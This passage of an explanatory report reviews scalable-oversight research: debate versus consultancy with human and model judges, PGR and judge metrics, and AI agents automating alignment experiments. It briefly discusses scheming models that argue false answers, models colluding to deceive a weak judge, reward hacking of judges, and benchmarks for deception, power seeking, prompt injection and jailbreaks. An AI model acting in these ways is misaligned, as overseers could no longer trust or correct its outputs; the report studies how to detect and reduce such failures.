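Carro and colleagues used human judges and showed them everything relevant except the correct answer. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges came from an online recruitment platform and agreed not to look anything up.

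The study covers 507 human judgments in five versions of the experiment. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 people who each read one debate, and the consultancy result comes from 80 others. The counts behind these percentages show where debate made a difference:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

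Consultancy and debate corrected about the same share of mistaken people, but 18 people abandoned a correct answer after consultancy, compared with four after debate. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically reliable, but the comparison between the groups is weaker. The debate group started ten points lower and finished about nine points higher, and a nine-point difference could easily arise by chance in groups this small. An accuracy of 57.6% is also poor for a supervisor choosing between two options. Carro and colleagues got better results when they grouped judges in threes after the fact and weighted each vote by confidence, with accuracy going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

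*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, also found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did. When people assessed claims about COVID-19, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The evidence for debate with human judges therefore doesn't come only from the 92 people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though both studies used short factual claims rather than long technical work.

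### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also had models judge their debates. Because the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers told each one to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, so that the judges would start out wrong about half the time. The table gives accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | No belief supplied | Belief supplied |
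|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these changes are statistically reliable: the gain for GPT-5.2 without a supplied belief, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Three small open models became less accurate without a supplied belief, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. According to the paper's title, weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, but the results better support the claim that some do and others do not.

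Average accuracy can hide the effect of debate, as it does for Claude Sonnet 4. After debate, the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, when it had been given a true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had been given a false one. Debate seems to have pushed the model further toward what it already believed, although neither change is reliable by itself. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy instead rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

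That contrast is hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. The models without a supplied belief are a cleaner test of judging, but they started so high that they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would also explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges, who could not see the text, benefited from debate.

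Groups of model judges also behaved differently from groups of people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven judges with different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so a researcher can't make up for a poor model judge by running it several times.

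### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

Jiang and colleagues kept the weak model judges and changed the rules of the exchange. They collected 620 cases from three expert-level multiple-choice tests in which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debate version, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the premise or step on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, scored between 11% and 26%.

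| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant's own answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of test, models and judge. One of the two answers was always right, so picking one at random would have matched the debate score. Trusting the stronger model would have beaten every method that used a judge.

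The judge also had very little to do in the collaborative version. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The result is therefore better evidence of how often two cooperative models settle on the right answer than of whether a weak judge can supervise them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. A judge that accepts nearly every consensus would offer little protection if both models were wrong or were working together to deceive it.

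Their figures also show that a judge's unaided score is a poor guide to its score after debate. On one set of graduate-level science questions, debated by the models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both judges scored 22.8% alone. After debate, GPT-4o-mini reached 69.2% and Gemma-3-4B only 46.8%. Although the two judges were equally weak by the usual measure, a researcher would have called debate a success with GPT-4o-mini and a failure with Gemma-3-4B.

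### Whether a model can stand in for a human judge

Running these debates is execution once someone has chosen the questions, debaters, judge and score. Replacing the judge takes little extra work, as Elasky and colleagues' rerun shows. An AI agent could plausibly run every variation described here.

Researchers have good practical reasons to use model judges. Carro and colleagues analyzed more than 75,000 model judgments but only 507 human ones, and Michael and colleagues spent about half a year collecting their debates. Nobody could recruit enough people to test hundreds of small changes to a protocol. In some applications the judge will be a model anyway, so a model is the right judge to test.

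But many researchers want to know whether debate would help people, and for them a model judge is a proxy for a person. The results so far give little reason to trust that proxy by default. Debate helped people in both recent studies, but its effect on model judges ranged from clear gains to large losses, depending on the model, what information it already had and how the prompt was worded. An agent that improved a protocol against one model judge might be fitting it to that judge's behavior, such as whether it checks a critic's claims.

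Researchers could measure some of this uncertainty. They could choose facts that the model judges can't have learned in training, so that people and models start from similar accuracy. They could then give both the same transcripts and compare which debates mislead each, since two judges with the same average accuracy may fail on different questions. Nobody has yet reported such a comparison. Researchers would still have to decide which people to use, because people paid to read a single debate may judge quite differently from trained staff who oversee AI systems every day.

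Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both parts of the condition before relying on any judge. They hope eventually to use debate for tasks such as evaluating research ideas and experimental designs, but measuring the critic's advantage over the judge requires known answers, which these tasks lack. Someone would therefore have to decide from results on code and puzzles whether the judge is good enough.

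## Choosing the baseline and the metric

After settling the task and the overseer, researchers have to choose a baseline for the method to beat and a metric for judging whether it did. A program can compute the metric in seconds, but people choose what goes into it, and their choices can make a modest result look impressive without any change to the method.

### The floor and the ceiling

The performance gap recovered doesn't have to start from a weak supervisor's score. The formula works with any floor and any ceiling:

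PGR = (method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% and a method scores 65%. If the ceiling, a model trained on correct answers, reaches 70%, the method has recovered half the gap, for a PGR of 0.50. If the researchers undertrain the ceiling model and it reaches only 66%, the same method's PGR rises to 0.83. Researchers have little incentive to catch this mistake, because improving the ceiling model can only make their own method look worse.

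A smaller gap also makes noise matter more. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.10 when the gap is 10 points and by 0.25 when it is 4, and a lucky training run can easily add one point.

Studies use different floors under similar names. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's score, so a PGR above zero means that the student outperformed its supervisor. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses the same formula for its "supervision gap recovered", but its floor is the strong model's score before any fine-tuning, so a positive result means only that training on easy data helped. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues use a rival training method as the floor, in which the same weak judge rewards solutions without a critic.

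That rival reached 72.63% on math problems, debate reached 74.74%, and training on correct answers reached 77.30%. Debate's gain of about two points over the rival therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the rival and training on correct answers. The judge model scored 66.70% when it solved the problems itself. If that score is the baseline, as in weak-to-strong experiments, debate recovered 76% of the gap and the rival 56%. Both calculations are legitimate, but the 45% isn't comparable to the "about half" that Burns and colleagues report for language tasks, because the two figures use different baselines.

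The 45% is also uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run, whereas Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs for the rival and four for debate. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of their 95% interval, the PGR would be 66%. They call the gain in accuracy small and put more weight on the finding that debate kept the judge reliable for longer.

### Ceilings that methods pass

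A ceiling is only the score one model reached after training on one set of correct labels, and methods sometimes beat it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports scores of 11.4% for a weak model, 19.6% for the ceiling and 21.8% for a method, which gives a PGR of 127%. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which trains reward models on weak labels, the best method beat its ceiling by an average of 0.11 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points to one reason a ceiling can be too low. The weak supervisor correctly answers some questions that the strong model misses even after training on correct labels, so a student that combined their knowledge could outscore both.

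Readers can tell that the ceiling is too low when the PGR is above 1, but the figure of 0.83 in the invented example with the undertrained model looks normal.

The formula is not meaningful when the weak model outscores the ceiling, because the gap is then negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) computed PGR for several weak models, found the differences uninformative and reported plain accuracy in its main text. Reporting the three underlying scores alongside PGR would solve most of these problems, because readers could then recompute it.

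Researchers also have to decide what data the ceiling model trains on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested reward models on kinds of preference data they had not trained on. The best method fell 5.45 points short of a strong model trained on correct labels from the new data, but only 0.23 points short of one trained on correct labels from the original data. Nearly all of the 5.45-point shortfall came from moving to new data, which would have hurt a perfectly supervised model too. Counting that loss against the method makes sense if researchers want to predict how the reward model will do in use, but not if they want to study weak supervision alone.

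A developer with a few correct labels could train the strong model on them directly instead of using them to train a weak supervisor, and comparing these two options may matter more in practice. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes an outperforming ratio for this comparison, which is the error of a strong model trained on the few correct labels divided by the error of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below 1, the developer would have done better to train the strong model directly, however high the PGR.

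The score also depends on when the researchers stop training. Burns and colleagues found that when they used the correct answers to choose the best stopping point, PGR was higher than at the end of training, by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on language tasks. They call using the answers this way cheating, since nobody would have them when supervising a superhuman model.

### Scoring a judge's verdicts

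In debate experiments the judge often has to approve or reject an answer, and accuracy is a poor measure of how well it does this when most answers are right. Suppose a strong model gives 90 correct answers out of 100. A judge that approves everything is 90% accurate, while one that checks the answers and catches most of the wrong ones can score lower if it also rejects some correct ones by mistake.

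| | Approves everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 90 | 78 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.50 |

By accuracy, the judge that does no work is better. Macro-F1 reverses the order. It starts from an F1 score for each kind of answer, which for wrong answers is

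F1 = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + wrong answers approved + correct answers rejected)

The checking judge has an F1 of 16/30, or 0.53, on wrong answers and 0.92 on correct ones, for an average of 0.73. The other judge has an F1 of 0.95 on correct answers but 0 on wrong ones, so its average is half of 0.95. Elasky and colleagues chose this average, macro-F1, because the share of correct answers varied between their settings and because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the model.

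The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely the verdicts track the truth, from −1 (always the opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The checking judge's MCC is (78 × 8 − 2 × 12) / 1,200, or 0.50. For a judge that approves everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Kenton and colleagues track the judge's MCC during training and define reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors, as a fall in MCC. Because MCC uses all four counts, it can reveal when a judge has become too harsh or too lenient.

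Macro-F1 and MCC both still depend partly on the share of answers that are wrong. If half of the answers were wrong and the checking judge made mistakes at the same rates, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.83 and its MCC from 0.50 to 0.67. It is therefore risky to use either score to compare judges across studies when one study's answers are mostly right and another's are evenly split between right and wrong.

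Both measures also treat the two kinds of mistake alike. On a set of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, a judge that approves 20 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones has the same accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC as a judge that approves 5 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones. But if the verdicts serve as rewards, the first judge is worse because it rewards more wrong answers. Rejecting a correct answer, as Elasky and colleagues note, only withholds a reward. If a wrongful approval counts three times as much as a wrongful rejection, the first judge's mistakes add up to 65 and the second's to 35. Nobody has measured whether the multiple should be three or thirty, and it surely differs between a homework helper and a system that writes security software.

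### Forced and open consultancy

A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is, even when the metric is sound. In forced consultancy, the usual form, the experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, so a judge that always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, so the same judge will be right as often as the consultant is.

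Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat forced consultancy on every type of task, but they caution that forced consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They then took only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own, and compared them with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other opposes it. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with these consultancies than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

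Those results favor debate if the metric is how often judges reject wrong answers. When the consultant had chosen a wrong answer, judges usually accepted it. They rejected wrong answers much more often in open debate, but they also rejected more right ones. On this evidence, a researcher who wants the most correct answers today would prefer open consultancy, while one who worries about the cases where the model is wrong would prefer debate.

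In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed open consultancy and argued that it could be safe even with a scheming model, meaning one that secretly works against its overseers. If training rewards the model for convincing the judge, and true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, the model gets more reward by arguing for the true answer, whatever its goals. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both forced consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the short-story test, if researchers trained the consultant this way. If false answers are just as easy to argue for, a scheming model can choose the false one every time, while random assignment would make it argue for the true one half the time.

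A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments defended the random assignment, arguing that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Starting from even odds makes it easier to see how much information the judge gets from the exchange. The researcher argued that open consultancy should instead be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted forced consultancy as a debugging baseline for people trying to improve debate, but not for people asking how best to use an untrusted expert. Another commenter doubted that truth has any advantage in consultancy, since a model could give a non-expert a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. They disagree about which comparison is fair, and more data from either baseline would not settle this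 because they want to know different things.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, try to avoid the choice by changing the metric. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models, OpenTrust would beat real oversight methods on judge accuracy while providing no oversight. Their alternative is the agent score difference:

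ASD = log(judge's belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the model argues for that)

If the judge's belief is 0.8 in a truthful model's answer and 0.6 in a lying model's answer, the difference in log belief is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both beliefs are 1, so the difference is 0, as it should be. In a small test on 100 grade-school math questions, debate scored best and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The experimenters must know the right answer and tell the model to lie, so the measure assumes that a model lying on instruction resembles one lying for its own reasons.

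The baseline can also be weak because it gives the judge less to read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debates about stories hidden from the judge with three versions of forced consultancy.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 9 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% | 5 |
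| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% | 2 |
| Debate | 77% | |

Most of debate's lead over a single consultant came from giving the judge both sides, which doesn't require the models to answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues also trained their judge model to be less agreeable, because it originally agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy easy for debate to beat. Even with a better baseline, judges became 4 points more accurate as the debaters trained, but no more accurate as the consultants trained. For future models, that trend may matter more than debate's remaining 2-point lead.

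Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy throughout, so the gains they found on three of five pairings can't come from forcing a consultant to defend an answer it rejects.

### What later iteration will optimize

Wen and colleagues gave their AI agents PGR as the score to raise, and they conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations, including the choice of metric. On a single task with a fixed floor and ceiling, PGR is accuracy on a different scale, so a badly trained ceiling will exaggerate the agent's progress but won't change how it ranks its methods. Replacing accuracy with macro-F1, or penalizing wrongful approvals more heavily, can change the ranking and therefore which methods the agent keeps.

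When the score is an average over several tasks, the floor and ceiling affect which task the agent has most reason to work on. If the gap between them is 5 points on one task and 20 on another, a one-point improvement adds 0.20 to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the first and 0.05 on the second. An agent told to raise the average would do better to work on the first task, even if the second is much closer to the supervision problem the researchers care about.

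## Letting AI agents iterate inside a fixed setting

Once researchers have fixed the task, the overseer, the baseline and the metric, they can change the method to raise the score. If this work is mostly execution, AI agents should already be good at it, because they can use the score to check whether each change helped. Two Anthropic studies published in 2026 tested this with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments on their own. The agents outscored human researchers in both studies, but they had many more attempts, and some of their methods stopped working outside the setting where they found them.

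### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the student could do much better than the supervisor, which left a large performance gap to recover. The supervisor still did better than guessing, so its labels carried some information. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

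Wen and colleagues built three datasets of questions with two possible answers. In the chat dataset, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In the other two, it decides whether a solution to a math or programming problem is correct. Each dataset has some test questions like those in training and others from a different or harder source. The agents worked only on the chat dataset. Wen and colleagues kept math and code for later tests, partly because agents could predict the labels there without using the weak supervisor.

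For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One trains the student on all the weak labels, and another uses only the labels the supervisor is confident about. A third uses no labels and draws out what the student already knows, and the last trains the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

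Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, the code for the human-tuned methods, and tools for training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could copy each other's code. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The run cost roughly $18,000.

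This is a large improvement, though the people and the agents did not put in equal effort. Two people working for a week can run far fewer experiments than nine agents working around the clock, and the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Nobody knows how high the people would have scored with as many experiments. The agents also saw their test score after every submission, so their best method was chosen partly because it happened to suit those test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

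### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and adjusts the labels before the student learns from them. On the chat dataset it has five steps:

1. Show the untrained strong model each pair of replies, A and B, and record how much more probable it makes "A" than "B" as the better one. Repeat this with several prompts and with the replies in both orders.
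2. For each pair, note how confident the weak supervisor was, which reply the strong model favored on average, how much its preference varied between prompts, and whether it agreed with the supervisor.
3. From these facts, estimate how often the supervisor picks the right reply on pairs of this kind. This needs no correct labels, because the method looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
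4. Combine the strong model's preference with the weak label, using Bayes' rule.
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

The fourth step uses the formula

P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better)

where the last term comes from the strong model. Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is reliable on such pairs, choosing B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the probability of A falls to 21%. If the supervisor is close to guessing, with 55% and 40% instead, A stays at 63%. The method therefore follows the supervisor where it seems reliable and otherwise falls back on what the strong model already believed.

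Statisticians have long used similar procedures to combine labels from unreliable people. In one of the even simpler methods, the student makes two passes over the half of the examples on which the supervisor is most confident, then three passes over all of them at half the learning rate. This method reached a PGR of 0.68, about three times the human baseline, although the people had also tried training on confident labels. The difference probably comes more from the number of variations the agents could test than from deep insight, and it may also mean that the human baseline was not hard to beat.

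### How far the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on the math and code datasets. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on math.

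The good result on math is some evidence that the 0.97 on chat was not mainly luck. But the failure on code shows that a method can depend on an assumption the agents had no reason to question. On the chat dataset, the strong model's untrained predictions were good enough to build on, and an agent could not have told from the score that this might not hold on other datasets.

The researchers had less success when they applied the label-correcting method described above to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Their best attempt improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method failed at its first step because the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, since they had the model answer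 with a single letter and did not let it reason first. The trial shows that a large gain on a small model can disappear on a large one, but it is little evidence about whether other methods would work, including the one that reached 0.97, because the researchers tried only this one.

### Assigned directions and free choice

The nine agents in the main experiment started from different research directions, each short and deliberately vague. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) quotes one direction, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that need no labels. Another was to change how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without directions. That team also beat the human baseline, with a PGR almost three times as high, but it improved more slowly and finished well below the team with assigned directions.

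The likely reason is that agents left to choose soon made similar choices. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on each family at a given moment. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0 bits, and if each works on a different one, H is about 3.2 bits. Without directions, variety fell quickly as the agents gathered around a few families, especially self-training, whereas agents given directions stayed spread out.

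The agents did worse when given more detailed instructions. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which each agent had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train the model in full and analyze the result. This produced worse results than having no workflow. Without prescribed steps, an agent would first test a hunch with a small experiment, but the workflow required it to take an untested hunch all the way to a full training run. Giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand also made results worse. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents had less freedom to drop them.

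These last findings come from development runs that nobody repeated at full scale, but they are still informative about what iteration involves. Deciding what to try next, and when to give up on an idea, looks like judgment because no rule gives the answer. But a wrong choice here wastes only a few hours, and the agent can see the mistake in its next score. It can therefore make many mediocre choices and still progress quickly, which it could not do when choosing a proxy task. Anthropic's researchers similarly argue that running many experiments may make up for a weaker sense of which ideas are promising, though this depends on experiments continuing to need few resources.

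### Ten alignment failures

The second study looked at model behavior instead of supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer, narrower title is more accurate, since every failure in the study already had public benchmarks.

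After other agents had surveyed the published research, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy the behavior of a stronger model. A run ended when progress stopped or after 48 hours at most.

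The score for each failure combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculates the share of the gap that the method closed, as in PGR, but here the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. It then takes the geometric mean of the n shares, which is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero, so an agent can't get a good score by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one.

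| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
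| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that come in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
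| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in three ways that the agents had not optimized for. On a hidden benchmark for each failure, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. They then trained models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large with a leading method for each failure, and the gains persisted. They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke a behavior and another grades the conversation. The trained models outperformed the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than Wen and colleagues had, though the larger models were still small by current standards.

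The final benchmark gains may have done little to make the models safer. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different places in the ranking, with lower scores meaning safer behavior. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the middle-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Because they tested only four methods per failure, they could not tell whether the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful or whether these small models could not become much safer.

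The improvements also came with worse instruction-following, which the capability check mostly let through. The check rejects a method if the trained model does clearly worse on general knowledge, school math or following instructions, but the tests are so small that a score can fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before that happens. Instruction-following scores fell for the reported method on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within statistical uncertainty, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

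In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit with around 2,400 examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. These figures do not show that the two models are about equally well aligned, because the agent was optimizing this audit directly and Anthropic's training has many other aims. The experiment may have worked because the agent could iterate on the production model, which it could not do in the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

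### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30, covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the same small model with it three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

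The researchers had to submit a complete method without seeing any results, while the agents could run a method, see which benchmark it had failed to improve and try again. The geometric mean penalizes untested ideas especially heavily, because a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, though some might have needed only a small fix that anyone would have made after one run.

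The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would typically be about 8 points too high. The 6.4 hours are also misleading, because five agents worked at once and started from a literature survey. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time and stronger incentives to develop good ideas.

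The agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on which results one compares. Anthropic reports that the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% across several runs. But the human figure averages single attempts, and the agent figure averages the best result from each long search. The agents' best method scored only about 20% higher than the best human one.

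Those two deception methods also share a central idea, which is to train the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The human version concentrates on prompts where the model is known to give in. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model learns to correct only the false one. The human researcher had described the training settings as starting values to tune, but nobody tuned them. In this case, at least, the agents' advantage seems to have come from being able to refine an idea that an experienced person had also found.

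### Starting from a human idea

Agents reached about the same scores whether they started from a human idea or chose their own. Chen and colleagues tested whether combining human ideas with agents' ability to refine them would help, using 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before trying to improve it, and could abandon it if something else worked better.

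They also tried giving different ideas to different agents. For jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had its own. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the gap was within the noise. Giving each agent its own idea made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team later settled at around 0.4 bits.

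This does not necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues, who found that agents did much better with assigned directions. Those directions were vague, and Wen and colleagues also found, like Chen and colleagues, that specific ideas did not help. They ran only one team of nine agents in each condition, while Chen and colleagues ran dozens of teams. Chen and colleagues' agents also used a newer model and had a survey of the literature. Nobody has yet tried vague directions in that setup, so such directions might still keep the search varied where specific ideas did not.

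It is also unclear whether more variety would help. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no relation between how widely the agents searched and how well they scored. In two further runs, they accepted only methods that a model judged surprising. The benchmark scores were as good or better, but in Petri tests the resulting method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

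These results don't show that the agents could do without human ideas, because all of them, with or without a human starting point, had read the published research and mostly stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a published technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the experiment, one more idea from an experienced researcher added nothing measurable to what the literature already provided.

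### What people had already decided

Before any agent started in the first study, people had made the choices that determined what a high score would mean. Clark's claim that setting directions was the only meaningful part people played leaves out most of what they did.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten failures, one at a time |
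| Models | One weak and one strong model, chosen for the gap between them | Small open models, chosen for their room to improve |
| Data | Chat preferences for the search, math and code kept back | Three to five benchmarks per failure, with one more kept hidden |
| Score | PGR | Geometric mean of the gaps closed |
| Rules | No access to the correct labels | No benchmark data, no stronger model as teacher, no clear loss of capability |
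| Limits | About 800 agent-hours | 30 minutes of training per method and up to 48 hours per run |
| Starting help | Code for earlier methods and a vague direction for each agent | A list of the benchmarks, with a hint on how to improve each |

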